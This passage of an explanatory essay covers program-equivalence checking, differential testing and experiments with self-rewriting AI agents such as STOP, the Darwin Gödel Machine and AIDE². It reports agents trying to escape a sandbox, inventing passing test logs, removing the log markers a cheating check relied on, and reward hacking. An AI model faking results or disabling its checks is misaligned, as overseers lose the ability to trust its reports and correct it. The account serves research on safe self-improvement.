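At $n=0$, both sides equal $s$. If the relation holds at $n-1$ for every total, it also holds at $n$, because

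$$g(n)+s=g(n-1)+n+s=h(n-1,\,n+s)=h(n,s).$$

Setting $s$ to 0 shows that the functions always give the same answer. The proof doesn't use the formula $n(n+1)/2$ or any other description of what the functions compute. Felsing and colleagues' tool found a relation of this kind automatically in about three seconds.

Their method can also prove that two programs give the same output on every input that meets a stated condition. They call this *conditional equivalence*. If the condition is "this day is not in $D$", the result is the proof the parcel agent needs.

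Felsing and colleagues say that the effort depends mainly on how much the programs differ, not on their size. One reason is that a tool can often skip routines that haven't changed. In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin replace such a routine with a black box whose only known property is that equal inputs produce equal results. If both planners use the same thousand-line routine to work out distances, the solver never has to analyze its code.

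This shortcut can cause false alarms. Suppose $P$ checks whether a distance is negative and $Q$ omits the check because distances are never negative. The solver doesn't apply this limit to the black box's output, so it may use a distance of −5 km and report a difference that can't occur. The agent then tests some days unnecessarily, but it doesn't miss a real difference.

Comparing two versions also means the agent doesn't have to formally define a good route. In *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman give this as one reason equivalence may be easier to prove than correctness. The old program, including its faults, serves as the specification, which is enough for an agent that only wants to know whether $Q$ is better than $P$. Because the proof is about two programs whose code the agent already has, the agent doesn't have to trust proofs that $Q$ will write later, which is where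 the Löbian obstacle arises.

### Why no tool can compare every pair of programs

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. For any program $M$, we can write two others. Program $A$ reads a number $n$ and always prints 0. Program $B$ reads $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps, and prints 1 if $M$ has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Both programs always finish, and they give the same outputs for every $n$ exactly when $M$ never stops. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

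Practical tools avoid the problem by sometimes stopping without an answer. In *Regression Verification using Impact Summaries*, Backes, Person and colleagues describe the existing techniques as sound but not complete. When a sound tool reports that two programs are equivalent, they are, at least under the tool's assumptions. But an incomplete tool can fail to prove that two programs are equivalent even when they are.

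A failed proof matters less to an agent that can also test, because it can put every unresolved input into $D$. Suppose the planners can differ on 1 day in 1,000, but the agent rules out differences on only 99% of days. It then needs 15,000 clean runs inside $D$ instead of the 1,500 it would need with a perfect analysis, which is still a hundredth of the number that random testing requires.

The analysis can take longer than the time it saves. *Incorporating Data Dependencies and Properties in Difference Verification with Conditions* (2023) compares verifying all of a modified program with first excluding the behaviour that the change couldn't affect. Excluding unaffected behaviour was faster in about 40% of cases. In about another 20%, it made the verification step faster, but working out what to exclude took longer than the time saved.

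### Differential testing and the Csmith study

If no proof is available, the agent can still run both programs on the same random inputs and check whether their outputs differ. This is called *differential testing*, and it doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

The best-known large study tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler resembles a self-modifying agent's proposer because its optimisations are supposed to make a program faster without changing what it does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers they printed. If one version's number differed from the majority's, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

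The difficult part was writing programs with only one correct result. The C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as adding two numbers whose sum is too large for their type, and lets the compiler choose what happens in 52 other situations. A program that depended on any of these could give different results under two compilers without either being at fault. Csmith analyses each piece of code as it writes it, adds run-time checks, and discards anything unsafe.

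Over three years, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. The GCC developers gave 25 their highest priority, which required fixing them before the next release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

Csmith found these bugs even though it reached little new code. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own tests raised the share of GCC's lines executed from 75.13% to only 75.58%. Yang and colleagues suspect that counting lines is too crude a measure, and that the random programs found bugs because they combined language features in unusual ways. Similarly, tests could execute every line of the small program above and still miss the input 0.

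The failure rates in such a study don't apply to ordinary use. Yang and colleagues adjusted 80 probabilities by hand so that Csmith's programs would exercise the parts of a compiler they thought likely to fail. An agent that asks a solver for days on which the planners disagree also gets an unrepresentative sample. It can use those days to find faults, but it needs the fair sample from $D$ to estimate how often $Q$ fails.

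Voting worked better here than in the experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in different ways. The parcel agent has only two programs, and one is an edited copy of the other, so it can't settle disagreements by voting. But faults that $P$ and $Q$ share don't affect which is better, and when their outputs differ, the agent can use the scorer.

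### What random testing found in a verified compiler

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's unverified first stage, all of which silently produced wrong code. One made CompCert get the comparison $-1\le 1$ wrong in some expressions by treating −1 as a large positive number.

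Two more bugs came from an assumption in the proof. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number inside one instruction, but the real instruction has room for only 16 bits. CompCert therefore produced instructions containing numbers too large to fit. The next tool in the chain rejected these instructions, as the developers had assumed it would.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which performs the optimisations, although they found many there in all the other compilers. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were in this stage. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find wrong-code bugs, even after about six years of processor time. Csmith didn't generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so these results don't cover those features.

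This is strong evidence that proof prevents the kind of error it covers. The remaining errors were in unverified code and in an incomplete description of the machine. An agent that has proved $P$ and $Q$ equal outside $D$ could make the same two mistakes, so it should also run both planners on some random days outside $D$ and check that the routes are the same. These runs won't rule out a very rare failure, but a single difference would show that the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong.

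### Checking code written by language models

Language models now write many candidate programs, and several recent systems check them by proof. *SkillForge* (2026) has models write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and compares each with a reference program. It checks first that the two accept and return the same types of data, then that their specifications are logically equivalent, and finally that they return the same output for every input the specification allows.

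The second stage matters because a program can satisfy a specification that is too weak. For example, a function that always returns 0 satisfies "the result is not negative". *VeriEquivBench* (2025) addresses this problem when there is no reference program. Its method checks that the code satisfies the specification and that the specification is precise enough to match what the code does. It then translates the specification back into ordinary language so that a person can judge whether it describes what they wanted.

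Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent is easier than proving it, but much less reliable. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) reports that simple rewrites of the code can cause the models to make mistakes. An agent could use a model's answer to decide where to look for inputs on which the programs differ, but it shouldn't use that answer to exclude any inputs from $D$.

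Other systems only check whether programs agree on tests. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a method where a model writes many solutions to the same problem, and a program groups those that give the same outputs on a set of generated tests. The method returns a solution only if its group is large enough, because correct solutions tend to agree while wrong ones fail in different ways. But with only 100 tests, two planners that differ on 1 day in 1,000 would usually end up in the same group.

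### Neural networks

Comparing two neural networks is harder than comparing two versions of a short program. A changed line of ordinary code often affects only some inputs, but changing a network's weights usually changes the output slightly on almost every input. The agent therefore can't look for a set $D$ outside which the outputs are identical. It can only check that the outputs are close, or that both networks choose the same answer.

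In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) study both questions for a common type of network built from ReLUs, simple units that replace negative numbers with zero. A computer can decide both questions for these networks, unlike equivalence for programs in general. But Teuber and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks always choose the same answer is coNP-complete, as others had shown for closeness. Every known method may therefore need time that grows exponentially with the size of the networks.

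Similar weights can make two networks easier to compare. A tool that analyses each network separately accumulates uncertainty about both sets of outputs. Teuber and colleagues instead follow the difference between the networks from layer to layer, and this stays small if the weights are nearly the same. In eight of nine comparisons, their tool was typically more than ten times faster than earlier ones at proving that outputs were close. But following the difference didn't help to prove that both networks always choose the same answer. A small difference in the outputs can still reverse the choice when two answers have nearly equal scores.

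Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, compare a network with a compressed copy of it, and require the outputs to be within $\varepsilon$ of each other on at least a share $\gamma$ of the inputs, rather than on all of them. They object that the stricter requirement fails a copy that deviates on 0.5% of inputs just as it fails one that deviates on 10%. Their tool calculates limits on the difference that hold for every input, and uses them to work out how often the difference can exceed $\varepsilon$. It uses the variance to get a tighter answer, but calculates the variance from the limits instead of from test runs, so it can't miss a rare deviation because a sample didn't include it.

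This is useful when a deviation does little harm, but it wouldn't have saved the parcel company. A certificate that two planners agree on 99% of inputs doesn't rule out a disaster on the other 1%. It also doesn't identify those inputs, so the agent can't concentrate its tests on them. Li and colleagues also worked with small networks, including ones for aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digit recognition, whereas language models are vastly larger.

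*MUC-G4* (2025) tries to reuse parts of a proof about the original network when verifying a compressed version. This worked relatively well when the compression rounded the weights, but removing parts of the network could increase the computation needed to find a proof. Retraining can change a network much more than rounding or removal, so the agent then has to rely on ordinary testing.

### When the combination is worth using

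The number of runs the agent saves depends on $\Pr(D)$. If $D$ contains half of all days, the agent still needs 750,000 clean runs to accept the parcel planner. The method helps most when the edit is small, the code is readable, and a failure would be rare but severe. If failures are mild, a few hundred random runs may already show which program is better, and the agent gains little from knowing where they differ.

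For a planner that is supposed to find better routes, $D$ includes nearly every day. If the new program is a complete rewrite, the agent may be unable to prove that it agrees with the old one on any useful set of days, even if the two are meant to behave identically. They may have no routines in common to treat as black boxes and no loops that run in step.

Many self-modifying agents combine ordinary code with a language model. If an edit changes only the code, the analysis can treat the model as a black box, provided that both versions use the same weights and the same random numbers. The agent can then prove, for example, that a new routine for handling errors has no effect unless an error occurs, and focus its tests on tasks with errors. But if the edit changes an instruction that the model reads on every task, the model's input differs between the two versions on every task. The solver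 has no way to show that the model's responses will match, so every task belongs in $D$.

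## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

Since 2023, several groups have built programs that use a language model to edit their own code. The researchers ran each new version on sample tasks and compared the scores. They couldn't focus on a small set of cases where the old and new versions behaved differently, because most of the edits changed how the program handled every task.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

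*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an *improver*. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores such code, prompts GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so it can take itself as input, given a function that scores improvers.

Zelikman and colleagues score an improver $I$ by its results on a set $D$ of sample tasks:

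$$\hat u(I)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D}u\bigl(I(u,s,L)\bigr).$$

Each task has its own scoring function $u$ and a first attempt $s$ at a solution, and $L$ is the language model. The improver works on each first attempt, and its score is the average score of the solutions it returns. In round $t$, the current improver produces the next one:

$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L).$$

$I_{t-1}$ appears twice because the improver edits its own code. That code may change completely, but the language model, tasks, scoring functions and number of rounds stay fixed.

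In the main experiment, a solution program had to learn a rule from examples, some of which were mislabeled. Each example was a string of ten bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. The program wasn't given the positions. Over five runs with GPT-4, average accuracy on 50 held-out problems rose as the improver rewrote itself. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five kinds of task not used in its development. On random logic puzzles the score rose from 21% to 75%, but on an assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

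With weaker models, the same loop made the improver worse on average. Only 12% of the runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. Some of its edits did little harm to the short solutions in the sample tasks but ruined the improver's own code, which was longer. One such edit replaced text at random, with a small probability for each line, which usually left short programs working but broke long ones.

An early version of the scorer also gave impossible results. It counted the predicted labels that matched the correct ones and divided by the number of predictions. One program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and its "accuracy" came out above 1,000%. This can happen when the software compares every prediction with every label. With 100 predictions, about 5,000 of the 10,000 comparisons would match by chance, for a score of 5,000%.

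Limits on computing time were also hard to keep. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limit on calls to the language model, programs that ignored it scored better, so the improver selected them. They also had GPT-4 write 10,000 new improvers and searched the code for attempts to run outside the *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can do. They found such attempts in 0.42% of the improvers, with comments giving reasons such as efficiency. Adding a warning to the original program didn't reduce the rate.

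### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that takes a software project and a description of a problem and edits the project's code. The agent's own code is also a software project, so it can edit itself the same way. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

The system keeps an *archive* of agents, which at first contains only this one. In each round it does the following:

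1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of one of the parent's failed tasks and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent, and adds it to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

A new agent can therefore enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The score matters later, when the system picks the next parents. An agent that solves a share $\alpha$ of its test tasks and already has $n$ working children gets the weight

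$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

and the system picks parents with probabilities proportional to these weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are almost equally likely to be picked. The system thus keeps returning to good agents without abandoning the others.

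Zhang and colleagues used two *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether an agent solved them. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about \$350, so the system tested in stages. Every new agent tried 10 tasks, and agents that could still edit code tried 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 and ranked in the top two then tried another 140.

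The language models that powered the agents did not change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used for SWE-bench, while for Polyglot, o3-mini solved the test tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits. The agents could change their tools, prompts and order of steps, but not the archive, the way parents were chosen or the tests.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. If none of the 80 agents had been better than the first, luck would typically have raised the best score by only about 12 points on 60 tasks, and by less on 200, so it can't explain the 30-point gain. The agents had learned to view and replace single lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose among them, and to take earlier attempts into account.

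On Polyglot, the best agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks the system had used to compare agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Part of the difference between these gains probably comes from choosing the agent with the best score on a small set of tasks.

### The controls

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

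| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version that always built on the latest working agent came closest to self-modification without testing. If an edit made the agent worse, the next edit started from the worse agent, and the system made almost no progress. The version that built on the best agent so far, which is close to the simple rule "keep it if the score went up", did far better. The full system did better still because it sometimes built on agents that had scored below their parents. Two such agents were ancestors of the best one on SWE-bench, and accepting only improvements would have excluded them.

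When the first agent made all the edits, the best score on SWE-bench still reached 39.0%, so almost two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the agent getting better at editing itself. The full system also had an advantage in this comparison, because its run cost about \$22,000 in model use and the control's cost about \$10,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably real if the controls vary about as much.

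The best agents also cost more to run than the first one, perhaps because they make several attempts at each problem. So the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% doesn't measure how much the agent improved at the same cost.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to new tasks and other language models. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the agent developed on Polyglot gained little more than one percentage point on the full benchmark when either of these Claude models replaced o3-mini. They count this as further evidence that the improvements carry over, though gains that small are weak evidence.

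### Faked test results

A coding agent normally runs a project's tests to check its work. In some cases, instead of running them, the agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the command as ordinary text, followed by invented output in which all the tests passed, and then summarised those results. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the system it developed with academic researchers, reports that the invented log stayed in the agent's context and that the agent later treated it as a record of real tests.

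This didn't directly affect the agent's benchmark score, because the benchmark runs its own tests after the agent finishes. But it shows why an acceptance rule shouldn't use results the candidate reports about itself.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the system to fix the fault. They changed the score to reward agents that didn't make up tool use, and tested each agent on three tasks. To detect made-up tool use, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the language model's text, the model was imitating a log.

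One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented tool use from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had disobeyed instructions by removing the log markers that the check relied on. The check therefore detected nothing, even though the language model could still invent results.

A rule that picks the highest score would choose the agent that had disabled the check. The researchers caught this agent by reading its changes, which the archive records. They had hidden the checking code from the agents while the agents edited themselves, and found that such cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code didn't prevent the cheating here because the agent could still change the log that the code read.

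### The flaws of SWE-bench Verified

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, to avoid wasting computing power on tasks nobody could solve. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published the selection, released an audit of it. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

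The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems have faulty tests. If a test rejects every reasonable solution, both the current program and the candidate fail it, so the comparison between them doesn't change. But the agent gets less information from the same amount of testing. A test that requires a detail the task never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message, does more harm, because a candidate that happens to match the detail gains a point without being any better.

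In a sample of 200 tasks with the same share of faulty ones, about 33 would be faulty. A candidate that passed eight more of the faulty tasks by matching such details would gain four percentage points. That is enough to pass a rule that accepts any increase, but far too little to account for the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain.

A model's training data may also include the published fixes for the benchmark's problems. An edit that helps the model recall these fixes will then raise the score, even if it doesn't help with new problems. Running both programs with the same model doesn't remove this effect, because the edit may change how much the model recalls. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1's input also included the hidden tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign that agents had stored answers to particular tests. The good result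 on Polyglot also suggests that much of the improvement was real, but 50.0% is a poor estimate of the share of new software problems the agent could solve.

### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with better protection against several of these problems. In the system, AIDE², one agent rewrites another, called the research agent. The research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a machine-learning model, and gets a score for each attempt.

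Each research agent receives the same budget in dollars for a task, so it can't do better by spending more. The agent sees a public score while it works. After it chooses a final solution, the system grades that solution on private data the agent never saw. The agent attempts each task several times, and its grade is the average over all the tasks. A rewrite replaces the current agent if its grade is the highest so far, which is the test rule with a threshold of zero.

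The research agent's search method, prompts and memory could all change, but its model was always Gemini 3 Flash. The agent that rewrote it used Claude Opus 4.7 and was the product that the developers' company, Weco AI, had built over two years. This rewriting agent never changed during the main run, which makes the run similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's control, where the first agent made every edit.

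Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the company's own agent. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. The company had announced its results in July 2026. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a consultancy's account of that announcement, gives figures that mostly agree with those in the September paper.

| | Noqta, July 2026 | Srikanth and colleagues, September 2026 |
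|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 100 steps | first agent and 99 rewrites |
| Share not accepted | about 90% | 93% |
| Best gain on MLE-Bench Lite | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Reward hacking, first and last agent | 63% and 34% | 55% and 32% |

MLE-Bench Lite consists of 22 machine-learning competitions, and its scores run from 0 to 1. The first agent scored 0.678 and the best rewritten agent scored 0.730, a gain of about 0.05. The company's own human-designed agent scored 0.708, only 0.022 less than the best rewritten agent.

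### How much of the improvement was real

The private grades prevented some mistakes. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received one had a higher public score than the current agent. The system could have accepted some of these if it had used the public score, even though they did no better on private data.

But the system compared 99 rewrites by their private grades, so the winner could still be partly lucky. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, and the seven accepted rewrites gained only about 0.011 each on average, so some may have been false acceptances. The system had no error budget or significance test like those Wu and colleagues use. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that one false acceptance can misdirect the rest of the search, because every later rewrite has to build on it and beat its inflated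 grade.

They therefore tested agents from the run on four benchmarks that the run had not used. The table shows results for the first agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85, and the company's own agent.

| Benchmark | First | Step 47 | Step 85 | Company's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench Lite | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
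| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |

Both rewritten agents clearly beat the simple agent that the run started from, which is good evidence that testing had selected real improvements. Their advantage over the company's human-designed agent is less clear. On FML-Bench the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. On ALE-Bench the rewritten agents won easily, but the company's agent did no better there than the starting agent. The agent from step 85 scored slightly lower than the one from step 47 on two of the four benchmarks, although its private grade was higher.

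The gains also depended partly on the language model. With Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash, the agent from step 85 scored about the same as the first agent on MLE-Bench Lite.

### Unneeded code and a repaired test

The final agent's search method divides attempts among five general strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have worked well. Its prompts to the language model contain a short summary of earlier attempts, while the first agent's prompts included all of them in full. The new prompts are up to about 50 times shorter, which leaves more of the budget for new attempts.

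Other additions did nothing. One rule, for example, penalised scores far from those of the other top solutions, to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out benchmarks, they found it had never changed the agent's choice. The system tests each rewrite as a whole, so useless code can stay in the program as long as the rest of the rewrite raises the grade.

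The agent also patched the scoring program for one task, which had crashed on every case if a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired the fault when it might have exploited it. The repair complicates the comparison, though, because some of the rise in the agent's grade may have come from the repaired test. A candidate that can repair its scorer may also be able to damage it, as the agent that removed the markers from its log had shown.

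### Less exploitation of the scorer

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues measured it by having the agents speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then ran each small program inside a larger one that trains a neural network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the small program had become over 2% faster by itself but crashed or lost more than half of that improvement inside the larger one.

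The first agent did this in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and the last in 12 (32%). The company's own agent did it in 15, so the last agent did better by only three cases, which could easily be due to chance. The rate can also fall simply because an agent speeds up fewer programs, and it would be zero for an agent that never sped one up.

With these reservations, the fall is encouraging, because the system never selected for it. Choosing agents by their private grades may have favoured those whose solutions also worked outside the public test. But Srikanth and colleagues say the data don't show which rewrites caused the fall.

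### What people had fixed

In all three experiments, testing found changes that raised performance on new tasks. A Gödel machine would probably have ignored them for lack of a proof.

People had made the problem easier, however, by choosing tasks that a computer can score easily and automatically. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), considers checking results the main obstacle to autonomous systems. He suggests that the process may stop after the first round if an AI can't tell whether its new version is good or bad. The experiments don't test this, because people supplied the scorers, so the agents didn't have to decide what counted as good.

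The language models were fixed too. The researchers caught the removal of the markers by reading the edits, but an agent that could retrain its model might change its behaviour in ways that nobody could find this way. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the agent rewrite its own training code in future, but left this out because of the cost.

The experiments also provide little evidence about rare disasters, which a test on 200 tasks would usually miss. Even if a candidate coding agent deleted the user's files during the test, SWE-bench would count this as one unsolved task, the same as a failure caused by a misplaced comma. The agent would still score higher than a rival if it solved two more of the other tasks.

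Some agents leave even less time for testing. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Comparing the old and new tools on a large set of tasks would interrupt that work.

The experiments also leave open whether an agent that is better at its tasks is better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is, since editing an agent's code is a coding task. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having their rewritten agent from step 47 and the company's own agent each rewrite research agents. Each did three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the rewritten agent and 0.782 for the company's, and three runs each were too few to tell which was better.

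## Judging a successor by the successors it will produce

The parcel planner only plans routes. If a candidate will also write and choose its own replacement, its value depends partly on programs that don't exist yet. A test of how well it does its current work doesn't measure those programs.

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) is a forum thread about a self-improving program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. One commenter agreed that testing a new version in a sandbox is useful for many things, but thought it would fail for an AI that keeps improving itself, because the main ability to test in version N+1 is its ability to create version N+2. Creating N+2 includes testing it, mainly for its ability to create N+3, and so on without end.

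Someone replied that abilities are correlated, so the tester doesn't need to test the whole chain of successors. Version N can give version N+1 other programming tasks that N finds hard to solve but can check. If N+1 writes precise programs for these, it can probably write precise changes to its own code too. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a program that can't factor a large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them.

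This avoids the regress only to the extent that the abilities are correlated. It also tests only skill, since programming tasks show whether N+1 can write good code but not what it will design N+2 to do. Another participant in the thread objected that a program could behave well in every demonstration and still have a flaw that distorts its goals "after a few recursions".

### Cutting the simulation short

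The agent could simulate the chain itself instead of relying on related tasks. It would run $Q$ in a simulated world, let $Q$ write a successor and hand over to it, and add up the rewards that the whole chain earns. It would have to stop the simulation at some point, and an agent that values later rewards less can calculate how much it loses by stopping.

Suppose the reward $r_t$ at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is below 1. If the simulation stops at step $T$, the agent misses at most

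$$\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=1{,}000$, this is about 0.004, out of a maximum total of 100. So if $Q$'s expected total over the first 1,000 steps is more than 0.004 above $P$'s, $Q$ is also better over the full future, provided the simulated world is accurate.

If each program takes 200 steps to replace itself, the simulation covers five generations. If it takes 10,000 steps, the simulation ends before the first replacement. The bound still holds, but only because the agent gives almost no weight to anything that happens so late. The later programs could do enormous good or harm without affecting the agent's choice.

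The bound is of little use to an agent that hardly discounts the future.

| Discount $\gamma$ | Highest possible total | Possible loss from stopping at step 1,000 | Steps needed to reduce the loss to 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.004 | about 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | about 9,000 | about 147,000 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | about 999,000 | about 19 million |

The Gödel machine doesn't discount future rewards, since its utility is the plain sum of rewards until it stops running. If it runs for a billion steps and simulates 1,000 of them, the simulation gives almost no information about the total reward without further assumptions.

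A simulated program also has less time to test its own successors than the agent had to test it. Simulating a program for $T$ steps takes more than $T$ steps of computation, so a program that is simulated for $T$ steps can't simulate its own successor for that long. The agent therefore sees $Q$ choose a successor on weaker evidence than $Q$ would have in reality.

The same fact resolves a paradox about a candidate that runs the acceptance test on itself, then answers wrongly if the test accepts it and correctly if the test rejects it. If candidates have no time limit, any test that always reaches a verdict will misjudge this one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses such a candidate to prove that no automatic test can accept every improvement and reject everything else. But if the test runs each candidate for only $T$ steps and counts an unfinished answer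 as a failure, this candidate runs out of time before it gets the verdict, and its score of zero is correct under that limit.

A time limit causes a different problem when the agent applies it generation after generation. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs that can be illustrated with ten tasks. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each successor solves one more task within the limit and gets one more task wrong. After five replacements, the score is 5, but the program would solve only five of the tasks however long it ran. Every replacement passes the test, and no program in the chain has tried to exploit it.

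Whether this is a real loss depends on the work. A parcel company can't use routes that arrive after the vans have left, so the score should account for the time limit. If slow answers are still useful, Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the decline. They don't establish how fast the decline could grow if the program proposing the changes adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

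### Scoring a program by its whole line of descendants

An agent that keeps its old programs can also produce several generations and see how they turn out. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such an archive, but it judges a possible parent mainly by the parent's own test score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that it should judge the parent by its *clade* (the program and all its descendants), a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley.

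If $C(a)$ is the clade of program $a$ when the search ends, and $U$ is a program's true performance, they define the value of $a$ as

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\Bigr].$$

A program's *clade-metaproductivity* (CMP) is the expected performance of the best program its line will contain, assuming the system can recognise the best one at the end. A mediocre program can have a high CMP if it is likely to have excellent descendants.

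Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that knew this value exactly could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final program's performance counts, that tests can be repeated without earlier ones affecting later ones, that searching for proofs uses none of a fixed budget, and that each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

These assumptions remove much of what makes the original problem hard, because Schmidhuber's machine has a single life and loses reward while it looks for proofs. Clade-metaproductivity also can't be computed exactly in practice, since that would require knowing how the rest of the search will go. So the theorem supports estimating clade-metaproductivity, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is good.

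The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates a clade's value as the share of tests its members have passed so far, counting all their tests together. Suppose program A has passed 6 tests out of 10, and each of its two children has passed 4 out of 10. Program B has passed 4 out of 10, but its children have passed 6 out of 10 and 14 out of 20. A's own score is better than B's, but A's clade has passed 14 of 30 tests (47%), while B's has passed 24 of 40 (60%). The system is therefore more likely to build on B. The system also tests successful programs more often, so they count for more in the average and bring it closer to the clade's best score.

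The system chooses parents by *Thompson sampling*. For each program, it draws a random number from a probability distribution based on the passes and failures of that program's clade, and it picks the program with the highest number. A clade with few tests has a wide distribution, so its programs sometimes get high numbers even after poor results. As the budget runs out, the system narrows the distributions, which favours clades that have already done well.

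Creating a program and testing it are separate decisions. After $N$ tests, the system adds a new program only if it already has at most $N^{0.6}$ programs, which allows about 16 programs after 100 tests and 55 after 800. Each test is a single task, so the system can stop testing a program that fails its first few tasks and spend the time on an older one.

### How well a score predicts descendants

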